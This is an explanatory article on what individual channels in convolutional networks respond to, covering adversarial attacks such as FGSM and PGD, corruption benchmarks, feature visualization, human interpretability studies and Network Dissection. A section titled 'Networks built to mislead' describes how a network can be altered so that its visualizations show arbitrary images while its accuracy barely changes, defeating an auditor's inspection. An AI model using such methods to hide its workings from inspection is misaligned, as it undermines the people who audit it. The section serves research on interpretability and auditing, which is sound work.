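# Individual Channels in Convolutional Networks: What They Respond To, and Which Ones Fail When the Image Is Perturbed

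## What a channel is, and what it means for one to fail

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model, used mostly on images, that passes a grid of pixels through a series of layers to predict something, such as what object a photograph shows. Each layer produces a stack of grids called feature maps. Each feature map records how strongly one learned pattern of weights matches the layer's input at each position, and a channel (or unit) is one of these patterns together with its map. According to *Learned Features*, a textbook chapter on interpretability methods, channels in early layers tend to respond to edges and simple textures, while those in late layers tend to respond to objects or parts of objects.

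Interpretability researchers study what goes on inside trained networks, and they examine channels one at a time to work out what each responds to. Robustness researchers measure how often a network errs when its images are noisy, blurred or deliberately altered. Both lines of work bear on which channels fail when an altered image leads a network to a wrong answer, and whether someone who had already studied those channels could have identified them beforehand.

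### From pixels to logits

The weights of one channel form a kernel, a small block of numbers learned in training. In convolution, the layer places the kernel over one patch of its input, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, adds up the products and stores the sum at the matching position in the feature map. The layer then shifts the kernel by a pixel or more and repeats the calculation until the kernel has covered the whole input.

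Take a grey patch of three by three pixels, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white, and a kernel of the same size:

$$
\text{patch}=\begin{bmatrix}0.2&0.2&0.8\\0.2&0.2&0.8\\0.2&0.2&0.8\end{bmatrix}\qquad
\text{kernel}=\begin{bmatrix}-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\\-1&0&1\end{bmatrix}
$$

Each row contributes −0.2 + 0 + 0.8 = 0.6, so the sum is 1.8. Over an evenly grey patch, the negative and positive weights cancel, so the sum is 0. Over the mirror image of the original patch, the sum is −1.8. The kernel therefore responds to vertical edges that brighten from left to right.

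Kernels in real networks have depth as well as height and width. A 3×3 kernel applied to a colour image covers the red, green and blue values together, so it has 27 weights. In later layers, a kernel covers every feature map of the previous layer, so a 3×3 kernel that follows a layer of 512 maps has 4,608 weights. It still produces a single number at each position.

In many networks that number next goes through batch normalization, which Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced to speed up training. The step subtracts the channel's mean $\mu$, divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$ (with a tiny constant added for numerical stability), and then applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and a learned shift $\beta$:

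$$
y=\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta
$$

Each feature map has one $\gamma$ and one $\beta$, shared by all its positions. During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ come from the current batch of images. Afterwards they stay fixed, and the whole step is one multiplication and one addition. With $\mu=0.3$, $\sigma=0.5$, $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=-0.5$, the edge patch gives (1.8 − 0.3)/0.5 − 0.5 = 2.5, the evenly grey patch gives −1.1 and the mirrored edge gives −4.7. The fixed $\mu$ and $\sigma$ describe the training images, so they stay the same even if fog or noise changes the typical size of a channel's sums. Ioffe and Szegedy already wondered whether recomputing them might be enough to adapt a network to new data.

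The last step, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), computes max(x, 0), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The channel's activation is 2.5 for the edge patch and 0 for both the grey patch and the mirrored edge, so later layers receive the same value from this channel for the last two.

The next layer takes the stack of maps as its input and repeats the procedure. Stacking layers widens the region of the image that affects one activation. Two 3×3 layers together cover 5×5 pixels, and three cover 7×7. Pooling layers in between shrink the maps, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each 2×2 square. At the end of the network, one or more fully connected layers, in which every input has its own weight to every output, turn the last maps into one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, and the network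 predicts the class with the largest logit.

### Why the channel is the natural part to study

A channel is a better candidate for a part with its own function than a neuron, the usual name for a single position in a feature map. Neurons in the same channel share the same weights, so they respond to the same pattern at different places in the image. For example, the first feature map of a network that takes images of 224×224 pixels can have 50,176 positions, all computed with the same 27 weights. Different channels have different weights. Channels are also few enough that a person could hope to examine them all. A network may have millions of neurons, according to *Learned Features*, but the nine main blocks of one much-studied network have only a little over 5,000 channels.

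A kernel does not necessarily respond to one recognizable pattern. Training adjusts the weights to classify images correctly, and it does not require kernels that a person could interpret. Because the next layer takes weighted sums over all the maps, a pattern that matters to the output could be represented by a combination of forty channels as easily as by one.

In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) compared two hypotheses. The first is that almost any mixture of channels shows interpretable patterns, so single channels have no special standing. The second is that training aligns single channels with separate concepts. They replaced a layer's channels with rotated mixtures of the same channels, which keeps all the information a classifier could use, and found fewer interpretable units. This favours the second hypothesis and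 justifies starting with channels. But random mixtures are a weak baseline, because a channel can be more interpretable than a random mixture and still respond to several unrelated things.

### The networks and image sets that recur

Much of the evidence on channels comes from a few networks built for a yearly object-recognition contest. The first was AlexNet, which has 60 million parameters and five convolutional layers (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*). Its kernels shrink from 11×11 in the first layer to 3×3 in the last three (textbook chapter, *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*). Simonyan and Zisserman (2014, *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*) used 3×3 kernels throughout and more layers than AlexNet. Their 16-layer version is called VGG-16.

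*Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. The network's modules run kernels of several sizes in parallel and join the resulting maps into one stack. Interpretability papers often refer to these stacks by names such as "mixed4d", the output of the module listed as 4d in the original paper.

| Network | Layers with weights | Kernel sizes | Channels | Batch normalization in the original |
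|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 8 | 11×11, 5×5, 3×3 | 96, 256, 384, 384, 256 | no |
| VGG-16 | 16 | 3×3 | 64 in the first layers, 512 in the last | no |
| InceptionV1 | 22 | mostly 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 in parallel | 256 to 1,024 per module | no |
| ResNet-18 | 18 | 7×7, then 3×3 | 64 to 512 | yes |
| ResNet-50 | 50 | 7×7, then 1×1 and 3×3 | 256 to 2,048 at the end of each block | yes |

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNets, in which a channel is harder to define. A ResNet consists of blocks of two or three convolutional layers, and a shortcut adds each block's input to its output, channel by channel. Channel 40 at the end of a block is therefore the sum of what the block's kernel 40 computed and what channel 40 held before the block. It has to be clear whether a claim about "channel 40" in a ResNet refers to the kernel's contribution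 or to the sum.

Most of the experiments use one of two image sets. The contest version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes, about 1.3 million training images and 50,000 validation images, and the networks above usually take crops of 224×224 pixels. CIFAR-10 is far smaller, with 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, split into 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Each image holds 3,072 numbers, compared with 150,528 in an ImageNet crop, so researchers can train and attack many networks on CIFAR-10 with less compute. Its images come from a larger collection, Tiny Images, which was retracted over sensitive content, according to the dataset's listing in the UCI repository.

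### Corruptions

The first family of disturbances, such as those caused by rain, a shaking camera or a cheap sensor, damages an image in the same way whatever model will process it. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard test for such damage, ImageNet-C. It simulates 15 types of corruption in four groups: noise, blur, weather (snow, frost, fog, brightness) and digital effects such as pixelation and JPEG compression. Each type is applied to the ImageNet validation images at five levels of severity, giving 75 damaged versions of every picture. CIFAR-10-C is the equivalent test for CIFAR-10.

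Because fog at a given severity may hide more than a change in brightness does, Hendrycks and Dietterich scored each network relative to AlexNet. For corruption type $c$ they added up the network's error rates $E$ over the five severities $s$ and divided by AlexNet's total:

$$
\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}
$$

The mean corruption error is the average over the 15 types, with AlexNet set at 100 by definition. In 2019, VGG-19 scored 88.9, the same network with batch normalization 81.6, and ResNet-50 76.7. On clean images, ResNet-50's error rate was 23.9% and AlexNet's was 43.5%, a ratio of 55%. On corrupted images the ratio was about 77%, so only part of the gain in accuracy carried over. When Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted each network's clean error to measure only the deterioration, they found almost no progress from AlexNet to the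 ResNets.

The ImageNet-C rules sensibly discourage training on the benchmark's own corruptions, since earlier experiments had found that fine-tuning on one type of blur did not protect a network against others. The selection of corruptions is also somewhat arbitrary. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) criticizes it for including three kinds of noise and four of blur but no occlusions, translations or rotations. A channel's response may therefore be stable under all 15 corruptions and still change when the object turns by twenty degrees.

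### Adversarial perturbations

The second family targets one particular network. An attacker who knows the weights can compute, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would raise the network's loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, moves every pixel value by the same amount $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction, all in one step:

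$$
x'=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x J\right)
$$

Here $J$ is the loss and $\nabla_x J$ is its gradient with respect to the image. The method is quick, but it is not designed to find the smallest change that would work, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) established the standard form of projected gradient descent (PGD). In this form, PGD starts from a random point near the image and takes many small steps of the same kind, projecting the result back into the permitted range after each step.

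That range is the perturbation budget. Ordinary digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and a budget of 8/255 lets each value move by at most 8 levels, or about 3% of the scale. A value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. The limit applies to each value separately, so the attack may alter all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image at once. Mądry and colleagues used this budget on CIFAR-10 with seven steps of 2 levels each. Seven such steps could move a value by 14 levels, so the projection is needed to keep it within 8.

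A robustness figure means little unless the attack is specified. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on PGD images and measured 87.3% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. With the same perturbation budget for each attack, accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. When they instead computed the seven-step attack on a conventionally trained copy of the network and fed the resulting images to the robust one, accuracy was 86.0%, so the harm depended on fitting the perturbation to the particular network's weights.

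The edge kernel from earlier shows how that fit works. Raising the three pixels on the right by 8/255 and lowering the three on the left by the same amount increases the sum by 0.19, because all six changes push it in the same direction. After normalization, the activation rises from 2.5 to about 2.88. If the signs are random, the changes mostly cancel, and the activation typically moves by about 0.15. The difference is modest with six weights, but the effect of aligned changes grows in proportion to the number of weights, while the effect of random changes grows only with its square root. For a weighted sum over all 150,528 values of an ImageNet crop, with weights of equal magnitude, an aligned perturbation has nearly 400 times the typical effect of a random one.

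Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are close enough to linear for this reasoning to apply, and the success of a one-step attack supports their argument. They also tested random noise as a defence on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A network trained with noise misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images, only slightly fewer than the 89.4% misclassified by a network trained without it. Training a larger network on FGSM images reduced the error on such images to 17.9%.

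Resistance to noise thus does not guarantee resistance to an attack. The reverse is less clear-cut, because Hendrycks and Dietterich found that one adversarial defence still made predictions noticeably steadier under common perturbations, even though later attacks had defeated it.

### When a channel fails

A network fails on an image when its largest logit belongs to the wrong class. A channel has no labelled correct output, so we can only judge its failure by comparing its activations on the clean and perturbed images in the same network. In the example above, the activation rose from 2.5 to 2.88. Whether that is a failure depends on the weights in later layers, since a large shift may leave the logits unchanged and a small one may change which one is largest.

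Understanding a channel's part in an error therefore requires knowing what the channel responds to, how it affects the output, and whether it still responds reliably when the image changes. Recording activations on ordinary images is enough to start answering the first question. The second requires modifying the network, and the third requires pairs of clean and perturbed images.

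## Finding the images that make a channel respond

To work out what a channel responds to, researchers either search an existing set of images for the ones that activate it most strongly or synthesize a new image that does so. Neither procedure changes the network's weights.

### Searching a dataset

To search a set of images, researchers run each one through the network and reduce the channel's feature map to a single number. They then sort the images by that number and look at the top few, often nine. To see which part of an image the channel responds to, they crop the patch around the strongest position in the feature map, or enlarge the map to the size of the image and overlay it as a heat map.

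The usual score for an image is the mean or maximum of the channel's activation map, and the choice can change the ranking. Suppose the map has 14×14 = 196 positions. A small object that produces an activation of 10 at one position and 0 everywhere else gives a maximum of 10 and a mean of about 0.05. A faint texture that fills the image and produces an activation of 1 at every position gives a maximum and mean of 1. The image with the object therefore ranks first by maximum but second by mean.

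The results also depend on the dataset, since a search cannot return what the dataset lacks. Things that appear together in photographs also appear together in the results. If the top images all show a dog with a tennis ball, as in an example from *Learned Features*, the channel may respond to the dog, the ball or both.

A short list of top images also leaves out most of the channel's activity. Nine images are 0.018% of the ImageNet validation set. If a channel is active on a tenth of that set, the list shows nine of the 5,000 images that activate it. A channel that responds most strongly to dog fur might respond half as strongly to carpets, but the top nine images would not show this. Researchers can also sample images from lower in the ranking, for instance around the 95th and 85th percentiles. The bottom of the ranking can be informative too, if they record activations before the ReLU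 sets negative values to zero. One InceptionV1 channel in layer mixed4d has its highest values for wheels and negative values for something that seems to have eyes.

### Synthesizing an image

Feature visualization avoids the dependence on existing photographs. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, argued that it separates what causes a channel's activation from what merely tends to appear alongside the cause. Their main objective is to find the image $x$ with the highest mean activation over the channel's map:

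$$
x^{*}=\arg\max_{x}\ \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{W}a_{ij}(x)
$$

Here $a_{ij}(x)$ is the activation at row $i$ and column $j$ of a map with $H$ rows and $W$ columns. The usual method, gradient ascent, starts from random noise, computes how the mean activation would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, adjusts all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats. Adversarial attacks use the same kind of gradient but start from a photograph and try to change the network's answer.

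For the edge kernel from earlier, the gradient of the sum at a single position is the kernel itself, with +1 for the three pixels on the right, −1 for the three on the left and 0 for the middle column. Gradient ascent therefore turns the right column white and the left column black, which raises the sum to 3, the highest possible when pixel values range from 0 to 1. The middle column keeps its initial noise because those pixels don't affect the sum.

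For channels deeper in a network, plain gradient ascent produces an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that activate the channel strongly but do not occur in real photographs. Olah and colleagues thought these patterns were closely related to adversarial examples. They did not fully understand the cause, but suspected pooling layers and layers that move the kernel more than one pixel at a time. When a 3×3 kernel moves two pixels at a time, some pixels fall under four placements of the kernel and others under one. The gradient at each pixel sums the contributions of the placements that cover it, so it tends to be larger where more placements overlap, and ascent leaves a checkerboard pattern in the image.

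One remedy is regularization, which here means subtracting a penalty for unnatural images from the objective. A common penalty adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row with the values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a penalty of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has a penalty of only 1, so the optimizer removes noise more readily than a clean edge. Since the edge is still penalized, this also suppresses real detail. Blurring the image after each step has a similar effect and the same drawback.

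With random transformations, the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly before each step. A pattern that depends on exact pixel positions no longer activates the channel after a small shift, but an eye or a wheel still does. Olah and colleagues found that even small transformations help considerably.

Frequency-space parametrization represents an image as a sum of waves, from broad gradations of light to alternating pixels, and the optimizer adjusts the strengths of these waves instead of the pixel values. Natural images contain far more of the broad waves, so the method rescales the waves to give each frequency equal energy. It also removes the correlations between colours. A step of the same size then changes coarse structure more and fine noise less. The best possible image remains the same, but the optimizer takes a different path and may end at a different local maximum.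 Olah and colleagues could not tell whether the method only speeds up the search or also acts as a regularizer.

Their standard recipe combined the last two techniques. It ran for 2,560 steps, and each step shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to five degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

A single synthetic image can still mislead, because it shows only one way of activating the channel. The program can produce several different images by optimizing a batch at once and penalizing similarity within it. For channel 143 of layer mixed4a, a single image suggested that the channel responds to the top of a dog's head. A varied batch included images without eyes, which suggested that it responds to fur texture instead. The dataset images broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. Penalizing similarity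 can introduce unrelated details, but in other cases it reveals that a channel responds to unrelated things, such as cat faces and car bodies.

### More realistic pictures

Some methods restrict the optimization to images that a generator, a second network trained to produce natural images, can make. Their results look the most like photographs, but a viewer cannot easily tell which details come from the channel and which from the generator.

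*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) introduced MACO, which needs no generator. It fixes how much of each frequency the image contains and optimizes only the phases, which determine where the crests of each frequency's wave fall. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO to inspect the units behind individual predictions.

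An image with realistic frequencies can still show irrelevant content. *VITAL* (2025) compared visualizations of whole classes in ResNet-50 by feeding the images back into the network. The network gave real tiger photographs a score of 0.86 for "tiger" and 0.14 for "tiger cat". It gave a MACO image of the same class 0.58 for "tiger" and 0.16 for "apiary". An image made with *VITAL*'s own method got the same scores as the photographs.

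Such comparisons favor images that resemble photographs. A top-activating photograph would pass them easily but would not solve the problem of the dog and the tennis ball. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) scores several methods partly on how closely their images resemble natural ones, but also cautions that no single score is sufficient.

Regularizers can visibly affect the optimized images. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) applied frequency-space optimization to features that a second model had extracted from a convolutional network. One of the penalties was designed to favour dark backgrounds, so a dark background in those images is not evidence that the feature responds to darkness.

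### Can people predict a channel from its pictures?

If a picture explains a channel, people who have seen it should be better at predicting how the channel responds to new images. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines the utility of an explanation accordingly:

$$
\text{utility}=P(\text{correct}\mid\text{with explanation})-P(\text{correct}\mid\text{no explanation})
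$$

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran such a test on channels of InceptionV1. Participants saw reference images for one channel, nine that activate it most and nine that activate it least, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The ten participants in the first experiment were right in 82% of trials with synthetic references, 92% with natural ones, and close to the 50% expected by chance without references. Synthetic images thus improved accuracy by roughly 30 points, and natural images, which the researchers had included only as a simple baseline, by roughly 40.

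In a second experiment with 23 participants, the gap widened to 72% against 91%. People familiar with convolutional networks did no better than lay people. Channels that Olah and colleagues had picked as especially interpretable were not significantly easier than random ones. This weakens the suspicion that published visualizations are clear because they were carefully selected.

However, the task may favour natural images, because the reference images and the correct answer come from the top of the same ranking. If a channel responds to feathers, both will probably show birds, and a participant can match the birds without learning that the channel responds to feathers. Borowski and colleagues replied that an explanation is meant to account for behaviour on natural images. That is reasonable, but it leaves open whether synthetic images are better at isolating causes, which was the original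 argument for using them.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this directly. They took photographs that strongly activate a channel and covered a 90×90-pixel square in one of two places. One placement lowered the activation as much as possible, and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the version with the higher remaining activation. The main experiment had five groups of 50 crowd workers. Each group saw either synthetic reference images, natural ones, a mixture of the two, natural ones blurred outside the most important patch, or no reference images.

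Participants without reference images were right 60% of the time. Synthetic images raised this to about 67%, and the three alternatives raised it to 66 to 67%. Always choosing the version that left the main object visible would have scored 63% without any knowledge of the channel. The two lead authors, who had designed the task, beat the crowd workers by only 1 to 6 points. A square of fixed size cannot cover a feature exactly, so the task may have been too crude to reveal a finer understanding. Still, the results showed no sign of the causal advantage claimed for synthetic images.

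### Larger models and less extreme images

These tests covered only InceptionV1. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended Borowski's task to 767 units from nine models, with about 30 people judging each unit. The models ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to a newer convolutional network with 89 million. Some had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. People scored around 80% with natural images for every model, and none of the newer models was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, even though larger models have more channels among which to divide their features.

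Natural images helped more than synthetic ones in every model where the researchers compared them, including a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks. Synthetic images of the robust network's channels were significantly more helpful than those of an ordinary ResNet-50, which fits the idea that gradient ascent finds fewer adversarial patterns in a robust network.

The same work also tested how much people learn from extreme images about the rest of a channel's range. For two models, the researchers kept the extreme reference images but drew the photographs to be judged from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of activations. Accuracy fell sharply even at the 99th percentile, and with synthetic references it dropped almost to chance. Channels that people understood well at the extremes were not necessarily easy to understand at less extreme activations. The activations tapered off smoothly,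 without a separate peak at the top, so there was no obvious reason to treat the extreme images as a different kind of response. This is a serious limitation for work on perturbed images, because most images, clean or noisy, activate a given channel well below its maximum.

### Replacing the participants

Testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units with people would cost about $25,000, by the same researchers' estimate. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, therefore replaced the participants with a model that rates how similar two images look to people. Let $E^+$ and $E^-$ be the reference images that activate a unit most and least, $q^+$ and $q^-$ the two photographs to be judged, and $s(q,E)$ the average similarity of a photograph to a set of references. The estimated probability of a correct choice is

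$$
p=\sigma\Big(\alpha\big[\,s(q^+,E^+)-s(q^+,E^-)-s(q^-,E^+)+s(q^-,E^-)\,\big]\Big)
$$

The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability, and $\alpha$ is a constant fitted to a small share of the human results. The estimate is 50% when the expression inside $\sigma$ is 0 and 88% when it is 2. The machine interpretability score is the average of $p$ over 20 such tasks.

The score correlated with human accuracy at 0.98 across models and 0.80 across single units, close to the limit of 0.82 set by noise in the human data. In a stricter test, the researchers used the score to pick the easiest and hardest units in two networks before anyone had judged them, and 236 new participants confirmed the ranking.

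The score was computed for more than 70 million units in 835 models, and InceptionV1 ranked first. More accurate models tended to have less interpretable units (correlation about −0.5). During training, a ResNet-50's average score peaked after the first pass through the data, then declined as accuracy rose. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that networks learn simple detectors for colours and shapes first and later replace them with more complex ones.

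An untrained network scored above chance, apparently because many of its units respond to colour. So a unit can score high because its extreme images look alike, even if it has learned nothing useful. Other automated measures share this weakness. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) averages the similarity between a unit's top five images, and *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) scores how clearly the example images share a theme.

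### Networks built to mislead

So far this section has assumed that nobody has altered the network to mislead the people studying it. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone who can modify a network can make its visualizations show almost anything while barely changing its behaviour on photographs.

Their first construction adds a small circuit to InceptionV1. Suppose unit $F$ responds to feathers and unit $D$ to doughnuts. The researchers trained a classifier $E$ to output 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image produced during feature visualization. This is an easy task, because visualization starts from noise and never passes through anything like a photograph. Three more units combine the signals, with $k$ a large constant:

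$$
B=\mathrm{ReLU}(D-kE),\qquad C=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(F-k(1-E)\big),\qquad A=\mathrm{ReLU}(B+C)
$$

With $k=100$, a photograph of feathers might give $F=8$ and $D=0$. Since $E=1$ for a photograph, $B$ is 0 and $C$ is 8, so $A$ is 8, the same as the feather unit. During visualization, $E=0$. If the noisy starting image gives $F=5$ and $D=3$, then $C$ is 0 and $B$ is 3, so $A$ is 3, the same as the doughnut unit. The gradient then flows only through $D$, so the synthetic image for $A$ becomes a doughnut.

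Geirhos and colleagues repeated the circuit for every unit in the last layer, which let them shuffle all the visualizations. ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make a visualization show a chosen picture, such as the Mona Lisa, by replacing $D$ with a unit whose weights encode that picture.

A second construction needs no classifier and relies on synthetic images usually activating a channel far more strongly than any photograph does. The researchers added extra units to a ResNet-50 layer and set their thresholds so high that natural images never activated them. Gradient ascent exceeded the thresholds, and the extra units then determined the resulting image. All 512 channels in the layer produced nearly identical visualizations, and the network's accuracy did not change.

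Later attacks adjust a network's existing weights. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* (2023), an attack replaced most of one channel's top photographs with goldfish, while its synthetic image still suggested cats. Disagreement between the two kinds of image can therefore be a warning sign, but agreement doesn't rule out an attack. ProxPulse, a fine-tuning method described in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024), changed both kinds at once across a layer of AlexNet and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. On a ResNet-50 output for wolf spiders, the method in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) moved the synthetic image closer to a chosen target, a Dalmatian, than ProxPulse did, and preserved accuracy better.

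### What ordinary training produces

Defenders of feature visualization can reply that nothing in ordinary training encourages such circuits, and Geirhos and colleagues largely concede this. They describe the tampering scenario as rarely plausible and treat their constructions as a proof of concept. Researchers studying their own networks have little reason to worry about a hidden doughnut unit, so the attacks matter most to an auditor examining a network that someone else trained.

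However, the constructions depend on the network processing synthetic images differently from photographs, and Geirhos and colleagues checked whether this also happens in an unmodified InceptionV1. They visualized units in the last layer, where each unit's correct class is known, and compared the activations that these images and photographs produce in every earlier layer. On their scale, 1 is the typical similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Through the first two thirds of the network, the visualizations scored close to 0, meaning that a synthetic cat was about as similar to a photographed cat as a photographed pizza was. Similarity rose only in the last third.

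This is good evidence that the pictures do not show how the network processes a typical photograph, but weaker evidence that they depict the wrong thing. A line drawing of a cat would also differ from a photograph in many texture channels but still show a cat. The check covers only output units, in one network and with one visualization method. Borowski's participants, who also worked with an ordinary InceptionV1, did learn something from synthetic images of its inner channels.

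Geirhos and colleagues also proved a general limit on predicting a unit's activation from its extreme images. Suppose a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 10, and someone knows which images produce those two values. For any other image, a guess of 5 can be wrong by at most 5. Without strong assumptions about the unit, no method that uses only the two extreme images can guarantee a smaller error, because another unit with the same extremes may behave differently in between. This holds even if the unit is known to belong to a neural network. Pictures of trained networks may still often be informative, but the theorem means that better optimization alone cannot make them reliable. The sharp drop in human accuracy at the 99th percentile suggests that the problem also arises in practice.

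Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always looking at dataset images as well. If the pictures selected for a channel all show fur, "responds to fur" is a hypothesis about the images that weren't selected. If it is right, the channel should respond to a fur coat and respond more weakly to a dog whose fur is covered. Among the many photographs that activate the channel only moderately, those with more fur should activate it more.

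## Giving a channel a concept label and checking it

To test whether a channel responds to fur, we need images in which someone has marked the fur. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) assembled a large collection of marked images and used it to label channels automatically. Most later methods don't use the markings, but they still choose the concept whose presence best matches the channel's activations.

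### How Network Dissection assigns a label

The collection, called Broden, merges five existing datasets and covers 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most concepts come with masks that mark the pixels where they appear. Scene and texture labels apply to a whole image, and a program gave each pixel one of eleven colour names. A pixel can have several labels, so a pixel on a black cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

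The first step is to decide when a channel counts as active. The program runs all the Broden images through the network and collects the channel's activations at every position of every map. The threshold $T_k$ for channel $k$ is the value that only 0.5% of these activations exceed. Each channel gets its own threshold, so it doesn't matter whether its activations are generally large or small.

A late feature map may have only 14×14 positions, far fewer than the number of pixels in a concept mask. The program therefore enlarges the map to the mask's size by bilinear interpolation, which computes each new pixel as a weighted average of the nearest activations. The pixels of the enlarged map with values at or above $T_k$ form the channel's mask, $M_k(x)$, for image $x$.

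The program then compares this mask with the mask $L_c(x)$ of each concept $c$, using intersection over union (IoU):

$$
\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}
$$

The numerator counts the pixels where the channel is active and the concept is present, and the denominator counts the pixels where at least one of these is true. Both counts are summed over the whole dataset before the division, leaving out images with no labels in the concept's category. For example, an image that nobody annotated for materials is left out when computing the IoU for "metal". The concept with the highest IoU becomes the channel's label, and Bau and colleagues call the channel a detector for that concept if the IoU is above 0.04.

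Suppose the dataset has 100,000 pixels and a channel is active on 500 of them. Wheels cover 800 pixels, and 300 of these are among the active ones. The union is 500 + 800 − 300 = 1,000 pixels, so the IoU is 0.30. Cars, including their wheels, cover 3,000 pixels, of which 450 are active, and the IoU is only 0.15. The label is "wheel". Now let the threshold admit the top 2% of activations instead of the top 0.5%:

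| Activations above the threshold | Active pixels | Shared with "wheel" | IoU for "wheel" | Shared with "car" | IoU for "car" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 500 | 300 | 0.30 | 450 | 0.15 |
| 2% | 2,000 | 600 | 0.27 | 1,500 | 0.43 |

The label changes to "car", although the network and the images are the same. Both labels are accurate for a channel that responds strongly to wheels and more weakly to the rest of the car, but each describes a different part of the channel's range of responses.

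The threshold also limits which concepts can be assigned to a channel. If a channel is active on 0.5% of all pixels, a concept that covers more than 12.5% of all pixels cannot reach an IoU of 0.04, even if every active pixel lies on it.

A cut-off of 0.04 is lenient. Two regions of equal size reach it when they share just under 8% of their pixels. The better matches that Bau and colleagues show include a train detector in a 152-layer ResNet, with an IoU of 0.29, and a house detector in VGG-16, with an IoU of 0.07. They report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. This supports comparisons between networks, but it doesn't make a single label near the cut-off trustworthy. Even a channel well above the cut-off can respond to something other than its labelled concept. For example, one GoogLeNet channel with an IoU of 0.14 for "airplane" also responds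 to white ellipsoids.

The philosopher Timo Freiesleben thinks such evidence is too weak to show that single channels represent concepts. His paper *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) sets two conditions for representation. The channel must be active when the concept is present, and removing or altering the channel must change how the network uses the concept. An IoU is relevant only to the first condition, and he considers many of the reported overlaps poor even by that standard.

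### Which concepts appear at which depth

Bau and colleagues compared their labels with human descriptions for every convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize 205 kinds of scene. Raters wrote short phrases for each channel after seeing the image patches that activate it most, and other raters confirmed or rejected the phrases. The longer account by Zhou and colleagues sorts the confirmed descriptions by type:

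| Layer | Channels | Confirmed description | Colour | Texture | Object | Material, part or scene | Raters accepted human phrase | Raters accepted automatic label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 57 | 36 | 19 | 2 | 0 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 256 | 126 | 45 | 53 | 22 | 6 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 384 | 247 | 44 | 64 | 109 | 30 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 384 | 258 | 19 | 72 | 127 | 40 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 256 | 194 | 12 | 23 | 114 | 45 | 91% | 71% |

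Colours account for 63% of the described channels in the first layer and 6% in the last, while the share for objects rises from 4% to 59%. The automatic labels show the same trend. Object and scene detectors also become more common with depth in VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152.

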